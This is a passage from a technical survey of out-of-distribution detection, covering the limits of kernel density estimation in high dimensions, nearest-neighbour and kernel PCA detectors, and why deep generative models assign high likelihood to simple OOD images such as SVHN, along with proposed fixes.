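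These figures somewhat overstate how many samples a detector needs. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that measuring absolute rather than squared error substantially reduces the required sample size, although it still grows exponentially with the dimension. A detector also only needs to rank inputs by density, not estimate the densities accurately. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, note that the network in Bishop's 1994 work had only 12 inputs and consider a KDE feasible there, although Silverman's standard would require the 19 million examples. On the other hand, density is easiest to estimate at the centre of a Gaussian, and the relative error is larger in the tails, where the detector makes its decisions.

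Engineers seem to agree that a KDE suits small problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021), which gives guidelines for choosing detectors for patient records, reports that a KDE can do very well with few features but that its performance degrades exponentially as features are added. Methods that compress the data first, such as autoencoders, are less affected.

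Scott's rule, the standard bandwidth rule, sets the bandwidth for each feature to its standard deviation multiplied by n^(−1/(d+4)). With 50,000 training points and one feature, the factor is 0.11, so each bump covers a small part of the data. ResNet-18, a common small image network, turns each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 512 features. The factor is then 50,000^(−1/516), or 0.98, so each bump is about as wide as the whole data set, and reducing the factor to one half would take 2⁵¹⁶ images.

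Kernels that wide distort the model badly. If the data have variance 1 in every direction, smoothing them with a kernel of standard deviation 0.98 raises that variance to 1.96, so a point drawn from the fitted model lies about 1.4 times as far from the centre as a real one.

One option is to fix the bandwidth h and accept the blur. The lecture notes show that the KDE then approaches the blurred version of the true density at a rate in n that doesn't depend on the dimension. But the constant in front of that rate contains h^(−d), which is enormous for a narrow bump in 512 dimensions. According to the notes, it also isn't clear how to choose h.

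### What each query costs

A KDE stores all the training data and compares every query with every stored point, whereas a Gaussian model stores only a mean and a covariance. For the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, a KDE needs 2.6 billion multiplications per query and 10.5 GB of storage at four bytes per number. A Gaussian model with a shared covariance needs about 6 million multiplications and 25 MB.

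On a good machine, the computation is less of a problem than it sounds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, timed an exact search through all the ImageNet features, which involves the same comparisons as a KDE. Running the network on one image took 7.0 milliseconds, and adding the search raised that to 10.3. Memory is likely to be the harder constraint in a car or a medical device, but buying more of it is possible, unlike collecting 10³⁸ times more images.

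### Why a KDE turns into a nearest-neighbour search

In high dimensions, the sum over all those stored points is close to a single term. Let D be the distance from a query to its nearest training point. That point contributes exp(−D²/(2h²)) to the sum, and no other point contributes more. The sum is therefore at least this large and at most n times as large. Dividing by n and taking the negative logarithm gives

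D²/(2h²) ≤ −log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/(2h²))] ≤ D²/(2h²) + log n

The factor (2πh²)^(−d/2) is the same for every query, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, the KDE score is the squared distance D² to the nearest neighbour, rescaled, plus an amount between 0 and log n. For 50,000 points, log n is 10.8, while D²/(2h²) is around 400 for a typical new ID input if there are 512 Gaussian features with variance 1 and h is 0.98.

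A detector depends on differences between scores, so a gap of 10.8 can matter even though it is small next to 400. In this example, the scores of ordinary ID inputs have a standard deviation of only about 15, so a gap that varied freely between 0 and 10.8 could reorder quite a few of them. Whether the KDE and the nearest-neighbour distance give the same ranking depends on how much the gap varies.

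*Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) shows that when the dimension and the logarithm of the number of points grow together, the KDE behaves in three different ways depending on the bandwidth h. When h is large, many points contribute to the sum and its fluctuations are Gaussian. As h decreases, the fluctuations stop being Gaussian. Below a critical bandwidth, h_G, a handful of the nearest points supply nearly the whole sum.

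For Gaussian data with variance 1, their equation for h_G is

(log n)/d = ½ [log(1 + 1/h²) − h²/(1 + h²)²]

With n = 50,000 and d = 512, the solution is 2.25, so Scott's bandwidth of 0.98 is far inside the range where the nearest points dominate. The theory also predicts how unevenly the points contribute, measured by adding up the squares of each point's share of the sum. This measure would be 1 if a single point supplied the whole sum and 1/50,000 if all the points contributed equally, and its predicted average is 0.81. The gap therefore stays close to its upper limit of 10.8 for most ID inputs, and the KDE ranks them much as the nearest-neighbour distance does.

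Choosing a better bandwidth does not change this. The h that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density is D/√d, which is 1.24 in this example, wider than the data but still well below h_G. Even with this bandwidth, the fitted log-density of a typical ID input is too low by about 120, so the density is too low by a factor of about 10⁵². If the features really were Gaussian, the log-density from a single fitted Gaussian would be off by only about 1.3, because it assumes the correct shape, whereas a kernel density estimator leaves the shape open.

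Biroli and Mézard's predictions closely matched a simulation with 10,000 training points and 200 new ones in 1,000 dimensions. Their theory covers queries drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not describe OOD inputs, but the bound above holds for any query. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which lets more points contribute than in this example.

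Nearest-neighbour distance takes less compute than a high-dimensional KDE and gives nearly the same ranking without a bandwidth. But a KDE that ranks inputs this way is no longer a useful estimate of the density. Each training point is at distance zero from the centre of its own kernel, so it scores about 400 lower than a new input from the same distribution.

### One density per feature

In one dimension, 50,000 points are plenty, so one workaround is to fit a separate KDE to each feature. The simplest version multiplies these one-dimensional densities, which assumes that the features are independent.

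Erdil and colleagues use this approach but replace the product with a trained combination. Each layer of an image network contains many channels, which are grids of numbers that each respond to one kind of pattern. The method averages each channel over the image to get one number, then fits a KDE to that number's values on 5,000 randomly chosen training images. A logistic regression combines the densities from all the channels into one score. It is trained to separate training images from adversarial versions of them, which are copies with small changes designed to mislead the network. These altered images also help set the bandwidths.

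The experiment in the table separates the effect of KDE from the effect of working in one dimension. The network was trained to classify CIFAR-100, and the entries are FPR95 in percent. TIN is Tiny-ImageNet, and LSUN and iSUN contain photographs of scenes.

| OOD data | Gaussian, whole layer | KDE, whole layer | Gaussian, per channel | KDE, per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 15.5 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
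| TIN | 24.3 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| LSUN | 28.7 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| iSUN | 29.5 | 33.5 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Average | 24.5 | 30.0 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

With whole layers, the KDE did worse than the Gaussian on three of the four datasets, as expected from the sample sizes above. Splitting the layers into channels removed more than half of the errors for both models. Once the densities were one-dimensional, replacing the Gaussian with a KDE gained less than one point on average and made results worse on SVHN, so the KDE's flexible shape contributed little. On CIFAR-10, the KDE did slightly better with whole layers than with channels, so splitting doesn't always help.

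The method also works on networks that don't classify. Erdil and colleagues trained a network to label the regions in brain scans from one source and tested whether the detector flagged scans from other sites or of a different type. Its AUROC was between 89% and 97%. Bishop's original method, a KDE on the input itself, reached 76% to 93% when the training scans came from one source, but only 17% to 62% when they came from another, with two results below the 50% expected from guessing.

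The computational overhead is modest, since each channel needs only 5,000 stored numbers and the number of stored images made little difference. In the CIFAR-10 timings, the method was slower than detectors that run the network only once but faster than the Mahalanobis detector, which also perturbs each input before scoring it.

The method ignores the relationship between features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The point (1.5, 1.5) is ordinary, but (1.5, −1.5) is very unusual, with a Mahalanobis distance of about 9.5. Each coordinate of both points has the same one-dimensional density, so a weighted sum of these densities gives both points the same score, whatever weights the logistic regression learns. The regression also needs adversarial images to stand in for OOD data, so the detector no longer relies on ID data alone.

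### Deep nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues use distance directly instead of estimating a density. They take the features from the second-to-last layer, rescale each vector to length 1, and score an input by the distance to its k-th nearest training point.

The comparison used detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets were photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and surface textures. The energy score is a smooth maximum of the network's raw class scores. The entries are FPR95 in percent.

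| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Energy score | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, all data | 59.0 | 68.8 | 76.3 | 11.8 | 54.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of data | 59.1 | 69.5 | 77.1 | 11.6 | 54.3 |

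Nearest neighbours had the best average of these detectors, but only because of the textures set. The energy score was better on the other three sets, and its average AUROC was also slightly higher (86.2% against 85.0%).

Nearest neighbours did much better with an encoder trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes away. On features from a ResNet-50 trained this way, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 38.5%, compared with 63.2% for Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10 with contrastive features, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 11.1% and Mahalanobis distance 16.5%. The local outlier factor, which held up well in the earlier comparisons with Gaussians, did much worse on these CIFAR-10 features, at 40.1%.

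The paper describes the method as "distributional assumption free", and it does avoid assuming that each class is Gaussian. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test that rejected this assumption for their features. But with so many examples per class, such a test can reject the assumption because of small departures that would hardly affect a detector.

The method makes other assumptions instead. It uses one distance threshold throughout feature space, so a widely spread class will trigger more false alarms than a compact one. It also assumes that Euclidean distance is meaningful, which is true only after the features are rescaled to the same length. Without rescaling, the ImageNet detector accepted nearly all the OOD images, because ID features tend to be longer vectors than OOD features, so two ID images can lie far apart while an OOD image lies close to the origin. Discarding the length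 is a modelling choice that depends on how OOD features behave. The paper's theoretical argument also assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense ID region.

The theorem about convergence rates also applies to the distance to the k-th neighbour, because that distance is implicitly a density estimate. It therefore cannot estimate density accurately in 2,048 dimensions. It detects OOD inputs to the extent that the encoder places them farther from the training data than in-distribution inputs.

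The estimate is probably coarse because k is large. Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000 on ImageNet, which has about 1,300 images per class. If most of an image's neighbours belong to its own class, the score is the radius of a ball holding about three quarters of that class, which is closer to a distance from the whole class than to a fine-grained local density. They chose k on validation data from ten values between 1 and 5,000. Finding a good value without any OOD examples is a separate difficulty.

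That coarseness helps explain why 1% of the training data did almost as well as all of it. Sun and colleagues also reduced k from 1,000 to 10, so the ball still held the same fraction of the stored points. The reduced set of about 12,800 images takes up 105 MB, and searching it added no measurable time to the network's 7.0 milliseconds. The smaller set is less reliable for rare kinds of ID input, which may have only a few images in the full set and none in the sample.

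Approximate search is the other way to reduce the computation. It typically sorts the stored points into groups in advance and compares a query only with points in the nearest groups. Sun and colleagues say that approximate search software can search billions of images in milliseconds, but their own experiments used exact search, so they don't show how the approximation affects detection. A search that skips some groups can miss true neighbours and report too large a distance, which makes a normal input look more suspicious. The stored features also still take up memory unless the software compresses them, and compression adds further errors.

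### Kernel PCA

The memory problem has a more radical solution, which is to replace the stored points with a fixed-size summary. Fang, Tao and colleagues, in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in 2024, do this with random Fourier features. These are M numbers computed from a feature vector z,

φᵢ(z) = √(2/M) · cos(ωᵢ·z + uᵢ)

where each ωᵢ is a random vector from a Gaussian and each uᵢ is a random angle between 0 and 2π. For two inputs a and b, the product φ(a)·φ(b) approximates the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), where γ plays the role of 1/(2h²).

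In principle, this could let an ordinary KDE run with little compute and memory. The average kernel value over all the training points is approximately the dot product of φ(z) and the average of φ over the training set, so one stored vector would replace 1.28 million. But the approximation has an error of roughly 1/√M, or about 0.016 for M = 4,096, which is far larger than the kernel values of around e^(−400) in the Gaussian example above. The approximation can work only when the bandwidth is wide enough to keep the kernel values large.

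Fang and colleagues instead apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the new features. They rescale each feature vector z to length 1, as the nearest-neighbour detector does, and compute φ(z). The score is the length of the part of φ(z) that the highest-variance directions fail to reconstruct. Ordinary PCA on the original features separates ID from OOD inputs poorly, which they attribute to a curved boundary that a flat subspace can't follow.

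On the same ImageNet test and two networks, kernel PCA had an average FPR95 of 48.6% with standard training and 32.1% with contrastive training, compared with 54.0% and 38.5% for nearest neighbours. Scoring one image took 0.086 milliseconds instead of 15.6, and storage fell from 20 GiB to 29 MiB. The 20 GiB is about twice the 10.5 GB computed above, which suggests that the nearest-neighbour search stored each number in eight bytes instead of four. Even compared with 10.5 GB, kernel PCA reduced storage more than 300-fold.

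As a trade-off, the detector no longer estimates a density. Its performance also depends heavily on the kernel. A plain Gaussian kernel, without the rescaling, detected OOD inputs very badly. Fang and colleagues list the need for hand-picked kernels and carefully tuned parameters as a limitation. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, tries kernels learned from data.

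The kernel also helps less when the detector is combined with another strong method. Fang and colleagues lowered their score's FPR95 from 31.4% to 17.7% by combining it with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations in the network. An earlier detector had already reached 18.7% by combining ReAct with ordinary PCA and dividing the reconstruction error by the norm of the feature vector.

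## Deep generative models of images: high likelihood for the wrong inputs

The architecture of a deep generative model builds in more assumptions about the density than a kernel density estimator does, and the model can learn a density over thousands of pixel values from 50,000 images. Some detectors that used these densities to find OOD images did far worse than guessing, even though the models generate pictures that look enough like the training data to suggest a good fit.

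### How the models compute a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network g that turns an image x into a vector u = g(x) with the same number of entries. Training moves the vectors of the training images towards a simple distribution p_U, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_U(g(x)) + log |det(∂g/∂x)|

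The Jacobian ∂g/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of every output of g with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which g expands a small region around x. Suppose an image has only one pixel, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and g multiplies it by 10. At x = 0 the Gaussian density is 0.399 and the expansion factor is 10, so the density of x is 3.99. We multiply by 10 because g spreads the probability near x over an interval ten times as wide.

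For a CIFAR-10 image, with 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, the Jacobian has 3,072 rows and columns, and its determinant would normally be slow to compute. Flows therefore use coupling layers. Each layer copies half of its input values unchanged and feeds them to a small network, which computes a scale and a shift for each of the other values. The log-determinant is then the sum of the log-scales. Glow, the flow in many of the experiments below, stacks many such layers.

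Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN need no Jacobian. They put the pixel values in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

Each term is the log of a probability over the 256 possible intensities, so the total is a log probability rather than a log density.

A diffusion model learns from images with increasing amounts of noise added, until only noise is left. At each noise level, the network learns the direction in which the density of the noisy images rises fastest. These directions also define a smooth path from every image to a noise vector, so the model behaves like a flow with infinitely many tiny steps. An integral along the path replaces the determinant:

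log p(x) = log p_noise(x₁) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt

Here x_t is the point on the path at time t, v is the velocity along it, and the divergence ∇·v is the rate at which neighbouring paths spread apart. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) computes the integral numerically and estimates the divergence with random vectors, so the likelihood is approximate but accurate. Variational autoencoders, another common type of model, give only a lower bound on the likelihood.

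### House numbers score higher than the training data

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Training images | Held-out ID images | OOD images |
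|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The model, trained on CIFAR-10, gives SVHN house numbers an average log-likelihood 1.075 bits per pixel value higher than new CIFAR-10 images, or about 3,300 bits per image. This corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high. The histograms show the whole SVHN set shifted upwards, so a few outliers don't explain the result.

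Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and with flows trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet. The gap persisted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. If the datasets are swapped, however, so that Glow is trained on SVHN, it does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

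Newer models have the same problem. Ding and colleagues (2025) showed that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images still assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, although the same kind of model separated the two datasets when trained on a classifier's features. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 6.4% for a diffusion model on this pair. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) measured 10.5% for a continuous flow trained by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion training.

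A score with an AUROC of 6% is informative, since flipping it would give 94%. But with SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the unflipped score has an AUROC of about 99%, and an engineer without OOD examples can't tell whether to flip the score.

### Low-level statistics and simplicity

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation based on variance. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the mean image, which is roughly the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The difference in average log-likelihood between the OOD data q and the ID data p* is then about

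½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

For a Glow model whose Jacobian determinant is the same for all images, the curvature ∇² log p is negative, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has a smaller variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. "Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" confirmed the related prediction that reducing the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey increases the likelihood.

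Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance explanation by adding faint noise to the SVHN images. SVHN's likelihood dropped below CIFAR-10's, although its pixel variance barely moved, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and stayed well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. They give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of the 256 intensity levels. The determinant in their Glow model varies between images, so the result doesn't contradict the derivation for constant determinants, but it does rule out variance as the general explanation.

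The noise changes how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failure to "background" statistics, which contribute to the likelihood but are of little use for identifying the input. Their clearest example uses DNA rather than images. They trained a recurrent network on DNA from known bacteria and tried to detect DNA from bacteria discovered later, with an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C bases in a sequence, which varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria, so a sequence from an unknown species could get a high likelihood just by having a lot of G and C.

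For images, the corresponding property is simplicity. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood closely follows how much PNG can compress an image. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern within the CIFAR-10 test set, without any OOD data. They ranked the images by density under several models and compared each ranking with one by JPEG compressibility. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN), 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT (an autoregressive transformer). Smooth images with plain backgrounds had the highest density and cluttered ones the lowest. The one exception was a density estimate from the features of DINOv2, a network trained on much larger images, but on ImageNet it followed the pattern too.

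An identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem makes the role of simplicity more precise. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from it. With P for the ID distribution, Q for the OOD distribution, p_θ for the model and H for entropy, a measure of unpredictability,

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

A useful detector needs the left side to be positive. If the OOD images are much simpler than the ID images, H(Q) − H(P) is a large negative number, and only a large divergence KL(Q‖p_θ) can offset it. Training reduces KL(P‖p_θ) without using samples from Q, so nothing ensures that KL(Q‖p_θ) is large enough. The identity also explains why erasing an image's content may not help. Kim and Yoon cite work by Osada and colleagues in which collapsing OOD images to a constant colour could make the reversal worse, because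 it removes more entropy.

### Bias built into the network

Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) attributed the problem to the architecture of flows. In Kamkari and colleagues' summary, the convolutional layers in these models mainly capture fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in all natural images. Any image with these correlations therefore gets a high likelihood, whatever it shows. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones, which improved detection on the problem pairs but gave worse likelihoods.

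Lu and colleagues found evidence of a bias toward simple images that doesn't come from the training data. They retrained models on only the least dense 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which are the most cluttered, and the ranking of the test images hardly changed. They then trained on only the single least dense image. The correlation between the new and original rankings was still 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT. Even when trained on one complicated image, these models gave higher densities to simple images that weren't in their training data. For PixelCNN++, the correlation was only 0.13, and the model ranked images more by their resemblance to the training image.

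An untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained one, so part of the bias comes from its architecture. The correlation was close to zero for iGPT and PixelCNN++. The architecture of flows can't fully explain the bias, since iGPT is not a flow, has no convolutional layers and acquires the same ranking only through training.

### High density, almost no probability

These explanations don't account for why a CIFAR-10 model never generates house numbers, even though it gives them such high densities. This can happen because probability is density multiplied by volume, and the volume that house numbers occupy can be tiny.

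In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log-density at a point is lower than at the centre by half the squared distance between them. The squared distance of a random sample averages 3,072, so the centre is denser than a usual sample by about 1,536 in log terms, a factor of roughly 10⁶⁶⁷. Yet samples lie about 55 units from the centre, nearly all of them between 53 and 58. A ball of radius 5.5 around the centre has only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume of a ball of radius 55. The smaller volume outweighs the higher density, so the chance of a sample landing in the smaller ball is around 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰.

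The typical set of a distribution is the region that holds nearly all the probability and where the log-density is close to its average. Choi and colleagues, and Nalisnick in a follow-up paper, argued that OOD images may lie in a dense region outside the typical set. An image of a house number could then have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution and still never turn up in the data. On this view, a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

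The Gaussian example shows that a region of high density can contain little probability, but it doesn't describe where an ordinary Glow maps SVHN's images of house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-likelihood into its two terms and found that the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so SVHN's higher likelihood came from the determinant term. The Gaussian term has to account for the higher likelihood only in the version of Glow with a constant determinant.

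Kamkari and colleagues explain how a fitted model can have a region of high density that it rarely samples from somewhere other than its centre. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one represents the ID data and is a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other represents the OOD data and is a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and a tiny mixture weight δ. The density at the centre of the thread is about δσ/ε times that at the centre of the sheet. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the density is 100 times higher at the thread's centre, though only one sample in 10,000 comes from the thread.

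Each additional direction in which the OOD region is thin multiplies the density by σ/ε. If house numbers varied in 1,000 fewer directions than CIFAR-10 images, and σ/ε were only 10, their density could be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times higher before allowing for δ. This makes the factor of 10⁹⁹⁴ measured for Glow less surprising.

To test the idea, Kamkari and colleagues estimated a model's local intrinsic dimension at each image, which is the number of directions in which its density is not thin. For a flow, they counted how many singular values of the Jacobian of the map from noise to image exceeded a cutoff. With a model trained on FashionMNIST, the MNIST digits had higher likelihoods but lower intrinsic dimensions than the clothes. Thinness doesn't explain why the thin region of high density includes house numbers in particular, and for that Kamkari and colleagues rely on the architectural bias that Kirichenko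 and colleagues described.

### Should the datasets overlap at all?

The typical-set argument assumes that the true CIFAR-10 distribution can produce house numbers, however rarely. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles, even with unlimited samples. If the two sets of possible images don't overlap, the true density of a house number is zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh showed that a change of coordinates can reorder densities, but it can't make a zero density higher than a positive one.

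If the two distributions overlapped, no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, and a wrong model could detect OOD inputs better than the exact one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated that a wrong model can do better by using a trained Glow as the "true" distribution, so that they knew its density exactly. They fitted another Glow to 40,000 of its samples and stopped training early. With celebrity faces as the OOD data, the exact density had an AUROC of 96% and the undertrained model had 98%.

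They also question why the typical set should define what is normal. For long sequences of ones and zeros in which each entry is a one with probability 75%, the typical set contains the sequences with about 75% ones. It excludes the all-ones sequence, although that is the single most probable one. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability are therefore not reasons to prefer it.

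The alternative is estimation error, and a very small error is enough to make OOD inputs more likely than ID ones. Suppose the ID distribution is uniform over a million items and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 OOD items. Each OOD item then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each ID item, while the average log-likelihood on ID data drops by only 0.01. If the same 1% went to 100 OOD items instead, each would be about 100 times as probable as an ID item, with the same drop in log-likelihood. The mistake is hard to detect from held-out likelihood, the usual measure of fit, or from generated samples, only 1% of which would be OOD.

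Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST. With ordinary maximum-likelihood training, the AUROC against MNIST was 9.7% and the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images was −1,550. When they changed the objective to also push down the likelihood of MNIST images, the AUROC rose to 100.0% and the log-likelihood fell to −1,562. The drop is about 0.02 bits per pixel, and the standard deviation of the total log-likelihood between training runs was already 6 or 7. So the architecture can represent a density that fits the clothing almost as well and gives the digits lower likelihood, but maximum-likelihood training doesn't find it.

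The experiment used MNIST images in training, which a detector for unknown inputs can't do, and it doesn't show whether the corrected model would reject anything else. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can test whether the true distributions overlap. Their account still seems more likely, because it doesn't require the distribution of animal images to include house numbers. It also fits the single-image experiments of Lu and colleagues, where the ranking can't reflect the distribution of the training data because there was only one image.

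Kamkari and colleagues agree that the datasets don't overlap but reject poor fit as the cause, because a model's own samples also get lower likelihoods than the OOD images. That doesn't seem to count against Zhang and colleagues, whose example with a million items has the same property. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can be badly wrong about the density of house numbers and still fit CIFAR-10 closely if the house numbers lie in a thin region.

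### What each repair needs

Most proposed repairs keep the generative model and change the score. Ren and colleagues use a likelihood ratio,

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and flag inputs with a low value. The background model p₀ has the same architecture, but they train it on copies of the data in which they replace 10% to 20% of the pixel values or DNA bases at random. The replacements should destroy the meaningful patterns and keep the general statistics, which then cancel in the ratio. This assumes that an input splits into independent background and meaningful parts, and that both models describe the background equally well. It also takes a second network and a choice of replacement rate. Ren and colleagues chose the rate on a separate OOD dataset, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10, and suggest simulated OOD data where none exists.

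Serrà and colleagues correct for image complexity by subtracting the size of the compressed image from the model's negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension. A higher score suggests that the image is out of distribution. Simple images compress well, so less is subtracted and their scores stay higher. The method needs no second network, but it requires a compressor suited to the data, which may not exist outside images.

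The typicality test scores an input by |−log p(x) − Ĥ|, where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. It needs no extra model, but it fails when OOD inputs have likelihoods similar to those of the training data. The original version tested batches of inputs and became less reliable as the batch size shrank to one.

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the Gaussian term and the log-determinant. The method fits a one-dimensional KDE to each statistic on the training data and adds up the log-densities. Each KDE has only one feature and tens of thousands of points, so the sample-size problem of the previous section doesn't arise. Looking at the parts separately matters because two abnormal terms can add up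 to a normal total. On a Glow trained on CelebA with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the typicality test had an AUROC of 63.4% and density of states estimation had 86.1%. Adding the log-densities ignores correlations between the statistics. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around all three together, reached 94.9%.

Kamkari and colleagues flag an input if either its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension is low. They set the cutoff for counting singular values using only the training data. For a flow, the method requires the full Jacobian, which Bomatter and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for modern flow-matching models. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the reported AUROC uses the best pair at each rate. An engineer would need OOD examples to find that pair, so this AUROC is somewhat optimistic.

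The table gives AUROC in percent, first with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, then with the two swapped. The columns come from Morningstar, Kamkari, Bomatter, and Kim and Yoon, with their colleagues. The ensemble score, from Choi and colleagues, is the mean of the log-likelihoods from five trained models minus their variance.

| Score | Glow (2020) | Normalizing flow (2024) | Flow matching (2026) | Residual flow (2026) |
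|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.4 / 99.0 | 6.3 / 98.7 | 10.5 / 98.0 | 2.6 / 99.7 |
| Ensemble | 14.3 / 80.2 | – | 33.2 / 74.5 | – |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.4 / 81.9 | 29.9 / 30.2 | – | 85.1 / 96.4 |
| Complexity correction | – | 83.5 / 77.1 | 78.2 / 72.9 | 79.4 / 99.1 |
| Typicality | 87.0 / 97.0 | – | 79.0 / 95.4 | 88.7 / 99.4 |
| Density of states | 97.3 / 98.8 | – | 80.2 / 98.4 | – |
| Likelihood and dimension | – | 93.6 / 98.7 | – | – |

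The likelihood ratio is the least consistent, perhaps because it depends on the quality of the background model. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that it works better with autoregressive models than with other kinds. Several repairs also lose accuracy on the reverse pair, where the plain likelihood already works. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that such methods have overfitted to the well-known failures, since evaluations often leave out the easy pairs.

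SVHN is also an easy test. Morningstar and colleagues measured 52.0% for the likelihood and 56.9% for density of states when they used CIFAR-100 as the OOD data for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The class Gaussians of Mukhoti and colleagues reached 91.3% on the same pair of datasets.

Results on CelebA depend partly on how the images are resized. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 99.9% when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, which blurs them, and 50.2% when the CelebA images were shrunk instead.

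### Two methods from 2026

Bomatter and colleagues discard the likelihood and test the noise vector. If an image is ID, the flow should map it to 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They check this with two statistics. The first, the Anderson–Darling test, compares the sorted numbers with that distribution. The second treats the numbers as a signal and divides the standard deviation of its power spectrum by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher if entries are correlated. The score is whichever statistic is more extreme relative to its values on ID calibration images.

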